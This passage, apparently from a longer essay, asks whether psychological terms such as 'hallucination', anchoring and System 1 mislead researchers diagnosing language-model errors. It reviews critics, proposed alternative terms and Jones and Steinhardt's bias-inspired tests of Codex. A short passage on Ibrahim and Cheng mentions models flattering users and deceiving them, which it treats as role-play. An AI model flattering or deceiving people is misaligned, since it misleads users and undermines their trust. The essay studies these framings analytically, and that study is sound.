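# Do Human Cognitive-Bias Terms Mislead the Diagnosis of Language Model Errors?

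## Human error terms and how language models came to be described with them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. When a model makes an error, researchers and journalists tend to describe it in borrowed terms, words that psychologists and psychiatrists developed for human error or mental disorder. They say that the model hallucinates, is overconfident, or shows anchoring or some other cognitive bias. Critics argue that these terms suggest the wrong causes and therefore the wrong repairs. Defenders reply that the terms have led to good tests, or that programs trained on human writing do err in human ways.

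### One error, two descriptions

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a small trial with DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model. They asked it three times for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

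In psychological terms, the model hallucinated a date and was overconfident, because it expressed more confidence than its rate of correct answers justified. Someone who takes those terms literally will look for a faulty grip on reality or a lack of self-knowledge. The obvious fixes are then the ones people try on each other: asking the model whether it is sure, urging it to be modest, and having it look again.

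The same event can be described statistically. A name does not predict a birthday, so a model that has not memorised this one can only spread probability across the calendar. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with one chance in 365 still scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the main tests are scored, so that models are no longer penalised for expressing doubt. Thinking of the error as a hallucination seems unlikely to lead anyone to that solution.

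(The statistical account has human comparisons of its own, though. Kalai and colleagues liken the model to a student bluffing in an exam, and they use "overconfident" freely. The comparison they reject is the one with perception. A bluffing student and a hallucinating patient are both human, and nobody would treat them the same way.)

### How a language model is built

Software first cuts text into tokens, chunks that are often parts of words and that the model handles as single units. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

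p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal weights, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next in a huge collection of text. To write, the system picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. If it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can get different answers, which is presumably why three attempts produced three birthdays. Always picking the most probable token gives a stable answer, but that answer can still be false.

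Kalai and colleagues think the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, rather than from this word-by-word procedure. They point out that any probability distribution over whole documents implies one over next words, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well add four more, as on an exam paper. Developers then post-train it using sample conversations, human ratings of its answers and problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training makes the model reliably produce one persona, the helpful assistant that users talk to. An error can come from either stage. The base model already has the spread of guesses over the calendar, while post-training strongly affects whether the assistant states one of those guesses or declines to answer.

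### What the human terms classify

Some schemes classify human errors by what a person visibly does, and others by the mental process that produced them. The first kind can be applied to machines fairly safely, but the second assumes a theory of how the errors are produced.

The best-known body of work on human error starts from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, and it uses terms for both behaviour and its proposed causes. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a norm of rationality, such as the laws of probability. A heuristic is the mental shortcut that supposedly produces it. For instance, people show a bias when they wrongly judge words that begin with r to be more common than words with r in third place. The proposed cause is the availability heuristic, by which people estimate how common something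 is from how easily examples come to mind, and it is easier to search memory by first letter.

Tversky and Kahneman inferred the shortcut from answers to questions they had designed to bring it out, and never observed it directly. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, applied this method to language models partly because it works without a full account of how a model works internally.

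The term "anchoring" can describe a behaviour or its supposed cause, and the two are easily confused. In an experiment that Jones and Steinhardt recount, people first said whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given number, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% when the number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. If anchoring means only that shift, anyone can check whether a model does something similar. But the 1974 paper also proposed that the shift occurs because people start from the anchor and adjust too little, and psychologists have since proposed competing explanations. A researcher who writes that a model "shows anchoring" may mean only the shift, or both the shift and the explanation.

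Dual-process accounts were about causes from the start. They trace judgement to a fast, automatic process and a slow, effortful one, which Kahneman later made famous as System 1 and System 2. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five. On this account, the fast process produced the wrong answer and the slow one failed to check it. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind divides so neatly. Anyone who calls a model's error a "System 1" error is still making a claim about the model's internal processes, and that claim implies a fix, which is to make the model slow down.

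James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, also classified errors by cause. In *Human Error* (1990), he sorted them by the stage at which an action goes wrong. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person doesn't carry it out as intended. In a lapse, the person forgets something, often a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is bad. The same wrong button press can be a slip or a mistake, depending on what the operator meant to do.

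Of Reason's categories, "mistake" best fits the birthday error, if we accept that the model had a plan. A slip requires that the model intended one date and produced another, but its three different answers give little sign of an intended date. A lapse requires that the model once had the date and failed to retrieve it, but if Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training text, there was nothing to retrieve. Reason's categories might still be useful for models, but someone has to examine the model's internal workings before applying them.

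### Four meanings of "bias"

"Bias" brings a further difficulty, because people who build and study language models also use the word in three other senses.

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value and the true one, E[θ̂] − θ. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy on average is biased in this sense, which does not imply irrationality. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning program prefer one generalisation over another when both fit its data equally well. A program without it could memorise its examples but would have no basis for answering about new cases, so a program needs some inductive bias to generalise. Social bias is systematic unfairness towards a group of people, or stereotyping of them, as when a model makes every nurse a woman. It is judged against a norm of fairness, whereas cognitive bias is judged against a norm of rational judgement.

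One tendency can fall under several of these. Inspired by the availability heuristic, Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes program code, and found that it leaned towards solutions resembling frequent examples in its training data. This is a systematic departure from the right answer to the programmer's request, so "cognitive bias" is a fair enough name for it. But next-token prediction rewards a preference for what is frequent in the training data, so a statistician who used that data as the standard might find no bias at all. The same preference in a story about nurses would be a social bias. Removing it everywhere would probably damage the model, since much of what the model gets right also depends on knowing what usually follows what.

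### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Computer scientists have used the word "hallucinate" since at least 1971, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023). In some of the best-documented early cases, the word described a result they wanted. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986), Mjolsness set out to design a network that would remove noise from fingerprint images. The first stage, which he called hallucination, was a network that would turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. He planned to give the network the right range of outputs first and then tie them to real fingerprints.

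*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) used the word in a similar way. Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and the paper's algorithm enlarged pictures as small as 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. For each spot in the picture, it found the training face that matched best at coarse scale and used that face's fine detail as a prediction. The enlarged pictures showed eyebrows and lips for which the input held almost no evidence. The method did much better than standard interpolation on faces, but worse on a mixed set of pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process adds no new information. They also expected that a person shown the sharpened picture would be much more confident about whether they had seen the face before.

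Here, as in the birthday case, a program fills a gap in its evidence with detail typical of its training data, and the result looks right. The two cases differ mainly in whether anyone wanted the gap filled.

Early work on "hallucination" in language systems concerned machine translation. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, point to work from 2017 on translation systems that produced fluent output unrelated to the input. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the term for translations completely detached from their source. They found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of examples to the training data, made these errors significantly rarer. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, investigated the causes. They linked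 hallucinations that appear after small changes to the input with a theory about how learning systems treat rare examples. They traced two other kinds, output detached from the source and output that repeats in a loop, to particular patterns of noise in the training data. None of these explanations involves perception, and the term "hallucination" evidently did not prevent researchers from finding them.

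Researchers studying automatic summaries needed finer distinctions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds a vaccine trial in China that the article never mentions, that counts as an extrinsic hallucination even if the trial took place.

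Ji and colleagues also defend the word "hallucination". A psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise seems fluent and grounded in something, so readers have trouble spotting it. But a psychological hallucination deceives the person who has it, whereas hallucinated text deceives its readers. The comparison therefore describes the text's effect on readers and explains very little about the machine.

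Once models began answering questions without a source document, researchers extended the word "hallucination" to fluent falsehoods about the world, and lately to actions by AI agents that do not fit the agents' instructions or surroundings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these uses differ. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination, while a researcher on factual questions might not. The paper proposes that evaluators specify a reference world and a rule for which source wins when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The paper describes this as inaccurate internal world modelling,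 which sounds like a cause, but the formal test compares only outputs with the reference. A model whose internal activity tracked the truth while it wrote something false would also fail the test.

(Both surveys start the story late. Ji and colleagues credit Baker and Kanade with the first use in computer vision, and Liu and colleagues treat the translation sense as the original one.)

The public took up the word "hallucination" after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Maleki and colleagues found almost no definitions from outside computer science before that date. By October 2023 they had collected 333 definitions from fourteen databases, with no agreement among them. The University of Cambridge (2023) announced that its dictionary had added the AI sense and made "hallucinate" its word of the year, and Dictionary.com picked the same word. Usage has more or less settled on the sense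 of a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a model. This definition describes behaviour and leaves the cause open, though the word still suggests perception.

### When a term misleads

A borrowed term misleads researchers if it leads them to expect the wrong mechanism, to try fixes that fail while missing better ones, or to overlook errors that the term doesn't describe. A poor literal fit alone doesn't make a term misleading, since many technical words began as metaphors and do no harm.

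Mechanism here means the internal computation that produces a behaviour, or the training pressure behind that computation. Error terms differ greatly in how much they imply about mechanism. "Anchoring" implies almost nothing if it only names a shift in answers, while "System 1 error" implies a lot. Researchers can test these implications by examining a model's internal activity, or by changing its training and seeing whether the error goes away.

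A failed repair is weak evidence by itself that a term misled the diagnosis, because repairs fail for many reasons. The test also requires a better repair that another description of the error would have suggested. The birthday example provides only slight initial evidence. The prompt already told the model to answer only if it knew, as one might tell a person, and the model guessed all three times. Experiments are needed to determine whether new scoring rules work better.

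Errors are hardest to find when the vocabulary gives researchers no reason to look for them. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The usual taxonomy classes this as intrinsic hallucination, in the same family as the invented birthday, although the question contained the word and the model wasn't missing any fact about the world. Literate adults rarely miscount the letters of a short word in front of them, so psychologists never needed a name for the error. If the two errors have different causes, calling both hallucinations hides that.

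## The case that borrowed terms mislead

Critics think borrowed terms can misdirect the search for fixes, as well as putting unrelated errors under one label. They argue that a word such as "hallucination" suggests how the error came about. Researchers who accept that explanation, perhaps without noticing, run the experiments that would make sense if it were correct, so fixes based on a different explanation may never be tested.

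Any of these steps can fail. People can use a term without believing everything it implies, and a researcher who is misled about the cause of an error may still test every plausible explanation. Critics usually give good evidence for the first step and much less for the other two.

### Two warnings from before chatbots

AI researchers were making this complaint about one another long before chatbots like ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for, without changing what the computer does. But a programmer who names the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott wrote that such a programmer "may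 mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces this passage from a later paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. McDermott suggested that the programmer instead call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince himself or anyone else that it did some part of understanding.

McDermott's trick of replacing a psychological term with a meaningless symbol also works on explanations of errors. "The model gave a wrong birthday because it hallucinated" becomes "the model gave a wrong birthday because it G0034ed." The new sentence explains nothing, so the original can't have explained much either. An explanation that names specific causes, such as "the model gave a wrong birthday because its training text lacked the date and the scoring rewarded guesses," has no psychological word to replace.

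McDermott worried about names for abilities, but a name for a failure, such as "hallucination", can also imply an ability. Chris von Csefalvay (2025) writes in *Just noise in the neurons* that "anthropomorphising the flaws of AI anthropomorphises their faculties." Saying that a model sometimes hallucinates, for example, seems to suggest that it perceives things correctly the rest of the time.

In a 1985 talk to philosophers, *On anthropomorphism in science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued more generally that once we describe a thing in human terms, we can't control which human connotations the description brings with it. He told a mock history of physics in which stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, and heavier stones want it more. When Galileo discovers that heavy stones fall no faster than light ones, the explanation is kept by adding that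 heavier stones are also lazier. Explanations in terms of character can be made to fit almost any result. One could easily call a chatbot stubborn when it sticks to a wrong answer and timid when it abandons a right one.

Dijkstra's most detailed example concerned how programmers work. At a conference he had heard a speaker begin a sentence with "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", meaning two components of a computer network, and had walked out. In his view, such talk leads programmers to put themselves in a component's place. Since people live through time, they then reason by imagining what happens first and what happens next. This quickly becomes hopeless, because two components that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 orders, and a programmer who imagines a few dozen may well miss the ones that cause trouble. Dijkstra preferred to treat the program's text as a mathematical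 object and to reason about it without imagining it running. He thought that programmers used to imagining each step could hardly conceive of this approach.

That example contains every step of the argument, from the word to the neglected repair. But the diagnosis is Dijkstra's own, and programmers may think step by step simply because programs run that way. He also mentioned a group of computer scientists, whom he didn't identify, who had wasted several years on a distinction between the "obligations" of a component's environment and the "responsibilities" of the component. Engineers who verify software still separate what a component may assume from what it must guarantee, so if he meant that distinction, the metaphor may have served the group fairly well.

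Dijkstra's remedy is also unavailable for language models. Developers train a model instead of deriving it from a specification, so nobody can prove from its program text that it will give correct birthdays. Researchers first see an error in the model's behaviour and have to name it before they know its cause. A borrowed word is convenient at that point, and they do not yet have a better explanation than the one it suggests.

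### From a picture to a repair

In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) base their repairs for language model errors on an analogy with human thinking. They mention the concern that "hallucination" humanises a statistical phenomenon, but set it aside and compare language models to Kahneman's System 1, or intuition. In Kahneman's theory, deliberate reasoning has to supervise intuition, and they conclude that human reason must likewise govern AI. They therefore aim their repairs at the user, with prompts to reflect, cues about how to interpret an answer, and structured disagreement. They write that technical repairs, such as having the model look things up, can reduce hallucinations but only patch the symptoms.

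Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that System 1 is a metaphor and that they make no claim about a model's internal processes, but their ranking of the repairs seems to depend on the metaphor. If a model gives a wrong birthday because it doesn't have the date, looking up the date treats the cause. The lookup counts as treating a symptom only if we think of the model as an intuitive mind that needs supervision.

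Kambhampati and colleagues make a related complaint about the terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace", which researchers use for the text that many models produce before their final answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews their argument that these names have led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable lines of research. They would prefer "intermediate computations". A reader who sees the word "reasoning" may assume that the text records how the model reached its answer. That is an open question in each case, and the neutral name leaves it open.

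More systematic evidence comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 15% of the papers concluded that models need outside knowledge. Most of those, about ten papers or 11% of the total, had not tested whether simpler fixes would remove the error: rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing how the system picks its tokens.

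The critics predict this pattern, but the audit can't show that the word is responsible, because it didn't include papers that studied the same errors under another name. A vague word could also have this effect without suggesting anything false, because researchers who don't distinguish kinds of error have little reason to test for them separately. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* even claims that the metaphor slows progress towards reliable systems, but establishing that would require comparing what researchers try when they use different words.

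### Ibrahim and Cheng's five assumptions

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, are less interested in the words than in the assumptions behind them. (LLM stands for large language model.) They count human-like framings in research abstracts, but treat these as the visible part of a larger habit of thought. They identify five assumptions, one for each stage of building, studying and using a model:

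- Human-like methods are best for training models and getting them to perform tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, has a model work through a problem in words. In one alternative, the model's internal state goes straight back in as the next input, without passing through words at all.
- A model has to reason about human values in order to be safe and helpful. Control theory, which engineers use to keep machines within set limits, does without this.
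- Tests made for people also measure models well. McCoy and colleagues start instead from the task of predicting text and work out which errors that task ought to produce. They found that models do worse when the task or the text is improbable, and that this remained true of OpenAI's o1, which was built for reasoning.
- When a model's behaviour looks human, human intentions and standards apply to it.
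- Using a model is like talking to a person. In practice, rigid and rather unnatural formats often get better results than conversation.

The fourth assumption applies to most of the borrowed terms. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that psychological framing "may constrain our solution space", for example when researchers try to stop a model from flattering its users by telling it to be independent. Their fuller example is deception. If we say that a model deceives, we look for an intention to deceive. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues instead describe the model as playing a role, which suggests experiments that the first description does not, such as examining which characters appear in the training text and how post-training selects among them.

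They are less convincing on hallucination. They say the term hides the origin of these errors in next-token prediction, which is a reasonable but limited point, and they admit that they are simplifying. But they also say that readers call an output a hallucination because they don't find it useful, not because it is incorrect. That doesn't fit the usual definitions or the birthday example, where 3 July is the wrong date for Kalai's birthday whether or not anyone finds the answer useful.

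They have a better point about what people do with false output. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that hallucinated text can be valuable, partly because it tends to be more like a story. Researchers who think of such text as a symptom will only try to get rid of it. If they thought of it as something models do, they might also ask where it would be useful, as Baker and Kanade did with faces.

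Ibrahim and Cheng recommend a "both-and" approach and do not ask researchers to drop human terms. They credit thinking of models in human terms with some of the field's main advances, including chain-of-thought prompting and training models to follow instructions. They also accept that some human framing may be unavoidable for programs that learn from human text. They want researchers to notice the assumptions behind that framing and spend more effort on the alternatives. The role-play description they recommend is itself a human metaphor, which they like because it is precise.

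I find it hard to tell from Ibrahim and Cheng's examples how much the assumptions constrain researchers. Every alternative they list was invented by researchers in the same field, using the same vocabulary. The vocabulary evidently didn't prevent those ideas, so the claim has to be that it draws effort away from them, which is hard to measure. It is also unclear which practices count as human-like. Ibrahim and Cheng include splitting text into parts of words, on the grounds that the parts feel natural to people. But the common methods choose the parts by frequency, and often cut a word where no reader would.

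### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Other critics accept that these errors need a name and want a better one than "hallucination". Each candidate implies something different about the cause.

"Hallucination" suggests a false perception, which places the fault in how the model takes in the world. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, examine the term using George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, in which a metaphor explains an unfamiliar subject by matching items in it to items in a familiar one. Pantsar and Fabry say a metaphor can fail in three ways: the subjects may be too different, there may be no workable way to match them, or the supposedly familiar subject may itself be unclear.

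They conclude that "hallucination" fails in all three. Nothing suggests that chatbots have conscious perceptions. Perception also concerns input, while a chatbot's false statement is output. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what human hallucinations are and what causes them.

Only the second of these failures matters much for diagnosis. Few engineers would choose the wrong repair because they believed that a chatbot had conscious experiences. But someone who located the fault in the input might waste time there. In the birthday trial DeepSeek-V3 received the question intact, and as *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) points out, such falsehoods don't come from misperceiving the user's prompt. (Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK may be closer to a perceptual fault, since the model receives tokens and not letters.)

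OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In a footnote that Pantsar and Fabry quote, it wrote that the word "hallucination" can lead to "incorrect mental models of how the model learns", but it still used the word in the report.

The term "confabulation" places the fault in memory instead of perception. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false accounts, which they believe and tell without meaning to deceive anyone. Sui and colleagues give several reasons why people prefer this word: it doesn't imply that a model has senses or consciousness, it is more considerate towards people with mental disorders, and it makes clear that no malice is involved. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the medical journal NEJM AI, likewise argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation"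 is the better term to borrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile of generative AI risks. NIST applies it to false content that a system presents confidently. This definition describes the output and doesn't mention memory.

If the error is like a gap in memory, the natural fix is to fill it, by giving the model a source to consult or training it further. Such a fix suits the birthday case much better than one aimed at perception.

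Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers, think the medical terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" are mistaken for the same reason. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. His eyesight normally tells him about the world, and this time it has failed. They argue that a chatbot is only ever meant to produce humanlike text, so nothing special has gone wrong when that text is false. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) makes a similar objection, that both terms imply a malfunction.

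Hicks and his colleagues prefer the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They attribute to ChatGPT at least "soft" bullshit, which doesn't require an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. On this account, the same process produces both true and false answers, so searching for a broken part that produces only the false ones would be pointless. A developer would have to change the goal of the process or have someone check the results.

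That is useful advice, but they mainly want to change the word because, they argue, "hallucination" misinforms the public, encourages people to treat chatbots as human, and shifts blame away from programmers and users. The last point has some support. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. But the word could harm the public in all these ways without misleading engineers about how to fix an error.

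Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, think that any single replacement for "hallucination" would have to cover two different things. They use Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities. An error is wrong in a way we can understand. An irregularity violates the certainties on which meaningful talk depends, and the user cannot make sense of it. For example, a chatbot that gave the wrong year for a battle would have made an error, but one that insisted the earth came into existence last Tuesday would have produced an irregularity. The wrong birthday is clearly an error, and the three Ds in DEEPSEEK are arguably an irregularity, so this scheme might separate two cases that "hallucination" groups together. But it sorts outputs by whether a user can understand them, and two equally baffling outputs could have quite different causes.

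### Testing the replacements

"Confabulation" and "bullshit" are human terms too, as several critics admit. Sui and colleagues describe both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as analogies from psychiatry that humanise the machine. Freire and colleagues say that the alternatives also rely on metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words and ask what we would lose if we stopped using mental metaphors for these mistakes.

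They argue that "confabulation" has no settled meaning among specialists, and that its clearest sense concerns false memories of one's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have. The word also implies a patient who sincerely believes the story. Vannacci then distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation, for use in clinical settings. Doctors know a good deal about delusional patients, but very little of it is likely to apply to a chatbot.

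The term "bullshit" raises a different problem. Hicks and his colleagues say that ChatGPT is incapable of caring about the truth, whereas a human bullshitter could care but doesn't. They also claim there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs with any internal representation. That claim now looks too strong. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when the researchers altered that representation. This doesn't show that chatbots use such representations before stating a birthday. But anyone who took "indifferent to truth" literally might never look inside a model for signs that it tracks what is true, and so might miss repairs that use those signs.

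Kim and colleagues have done the most to make "confabulation" testable. When a model confidently gets a question wrong, they reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the way the model picks tokens. If any version gets a correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses doubt, they don't count the error as a hallucination. The labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

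They predicted that simple changes to the prompt would repair semantic illusions, while confabulations would need new knowledge. When they re-evaluated 14 existing methods using this distinction, repairs worked far better on semantic illusions. Part of that result follows from the definitions, because an error that survives every rewording will resist repair by rewording. Confabulations also remained the hardest to repair even when the researchers supplied outside knowledge, which is somewhat unexpected if missing knowledge is the only problem.

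The definition also allows lucky guesses to count as knowledge, because one correct answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would get at least one of ten independent attempts right with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, and would appear to have the knowledge. If the question asks for a birthday, the probability is only about 2.7%. The test is therefore more informative for questions with many possible answers.

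Even with these flaws, the test is better than arguing about names, and it passes McDermott's check. Kim and colleagues could call their categories G0034 and G0035 and still make the same predictions, because those predictions depend on the procedure and hardly at all on the clinical history of "confabulation."

Alternatives from outside psychology have problems too. Freire and colleagues discuss Mills and Angell's proposal to use "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the person reading the output rather than in the machine. That is more accurate about who gets fooled, but it gives an engineer no idea where to look. Maleki and colleagues suggest "fact fabrication" for the behaviour and "stochastic parroting" for the reason behind it, but "fabrication" can suggest an intention to deceive, and "parroting" still compares the model to an animal. Comparing a model to a library avoids minds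 altogether, but as Freire and colleagues note, a library doesn't recombine its books into new text. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) instead proposes matching more terms from psychology to particular errors, which adds some precision but also more metaphors.

Von Csefalvay dislikes "confabulation" as much as "hallucination" and would simply say that the model is wrong. That avoids misleading comparisons, but it doesn't distinguish an invented birthday from a miscount of letters, and an engineer needs more detail to fix either error.

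### When a metaphor stops mattering

The usual reply to all these critics is that technical words lose their original meanings. The word "memory" was used for people before it was used for computers, but no engineer expects a memory chip to work like human memory. On this view, "hallucination" is now just the name of a kind of output, so objections about perception are irrelevant.

In *Hallucination vs. Confabulation*, a short exchange on a forum for AI developers, one participant says that the community has accepted a definition of hallucination for language models. Frank-Rene Schafer responds that the word still "guides people onto a wrong path of thinking". Neither offers evidence, but both could be right if the word misleads some people and not others.

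The history of the term "hallucination" gives the reply some support. Engineers used it for years before the public did. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it in 2015 when his neural network generated an incorrect citation link. Machine translation researchers used the term and still found causes in their training data, and researchers who study summaries can check them for hallucinations against the source.

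In cases like these the reply works because a shared test has replaced the word's old associations. Freire and colleagues similarly accept mentalistic terms if writers make the terms' scope explicit and separate comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities. Understanding the mechanism also helps. Engineers design memory chips and know how they store a bit, so they don't need the human meaning of "memory" to explain how the chips work. Nobody yet understands language models that well, and people who lack an explanation are more likely to rely on what the word suggests.

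A metaphor can also be dead for one group and alive for another. A researcher who measures hallucination against a source document may think only of that measurement, while a doctor who reads that a chatbot hallucinates may think of patients. The same researcher may also use one word technically and another literally. A paper that calls a model "System 1" and concludes from the label that it needs a System 2 is still relying on the comparison with human thinking.

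The reply is weakest where people don't share a definition, because a word can lose every association with perception and still cover too many things. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

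## The case that bias research supplies useful tests

One defence of the bias terms is that a word like "anchoring" names a pattern in answers and does not, as critics assume, imply a theory of its cause. On this view, a researcher can use the term, and the method that comes with it for producing the pattern, without any opinion about what happens inside a model. Psychologists have spent half a century finding questions that people get wrong in predictable ways. If adapted versions of those questions expose real faults in language models, the terms are useful, whatever causes the faults.

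### Testing a code-writing model

The 2022 experiments by Jones and Steinhardt are still some of the best evidence for this defence. The two researchers wanted to find kinds of error in whole programs written by a model, which is hard because two programs can fail in the same way without sharing a line. They took a human bias, guessed at a comparable fault in the model, and altered a set of programming prompts so that the task stayed much the same but the fault, if it existed, should appear. Almost any clutter in a prompt might lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy wasn't enough to confirm the guess. The wrong programs also had to contain a telltale sign of that fault.

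The tests covered Codex and CodeGen, a similar model from Salesforce. Many of the prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks.

The framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when its wording changes, inspired the first experiment. Researchers placed an unrelated function above each problem, containing only one useless line, such as one that prints "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9% of the unaltered problems, and its accuracy fell by 22.3 to 30.5 points with the added function, depending on the line. It reproduced the line in 81% of its outputs when the function was present and 4.5% when it was absent. CodeGen reproduced the line in 70.7% of its outputs with the function and almost never without it.

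The anchoring test gave Codex a decoy that began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then went into a loop that printed the function's inputs. When the decoy contained at least one correct line, the loop appeared in 32% to 61% of Codex's solutions. With one correct line, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 29.9%, but with none it did not fall. In the one-line condition, 61% of solutions contained the loop but only 39% were exact copies of the decoy, so Codex was often blending the decoy with a real attempt rather than simply copying it. Giving the decoy a different name from the function Codex had to write made almost no difference.

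The availability heuristic led Jones and Steinhardt to test whether Codex prefers familiar solutions. Programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add first and then square, so the researchers asked Codex to add first. Over twelve such combinations of operations, accuracy fell from 50% with the usual order to 17% with the reverse. When reversing the order caused an error, Codex gave the solution for the usual order 75% of the time. The researchers got similar results when they phrased the prompts as definitions instead of instructions. However, they assumed that the usual order is more common in the training data and did not count how often each order appears.

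Their fourth bias was attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The researchers asked Codex for simple functions with misleading names, such as one named "product_plus_2" that adds its inputs. Accuracy dropped from 100% to under 5%, and in 52% to 80% of cases the program did what its name suggested.

Attribute substitution also led the researchers to a dangerous fault. If Codex swaps hard tasks for easier ones, it might mishandle a request with several conditions joined by "and". So they asked it for programs that would delete only the files that used every software package on a list. Codex got 90% of these prompts right when the list had one or two packages. With three or more, it wrote code that would delete the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts. Some programs deleted any file that used any of the packages, and others checked only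 for the first package. Checking only for the first package became more common as the list grew, as attribute substitution would predict.

These rates describe models from several years ago and are no guide to current ones, but anyone who can send prompts to a new system can repeat the method.

### How close the analogy has to be

Tversky and Kahneman's framing effect is a reversal of preference. They asked people to choose between two programmes for 600 people at risk of death. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance of everyone dying, most preferred the gamble. The two versions describe identical outcomes, so a consistent person should choose the same way in both.

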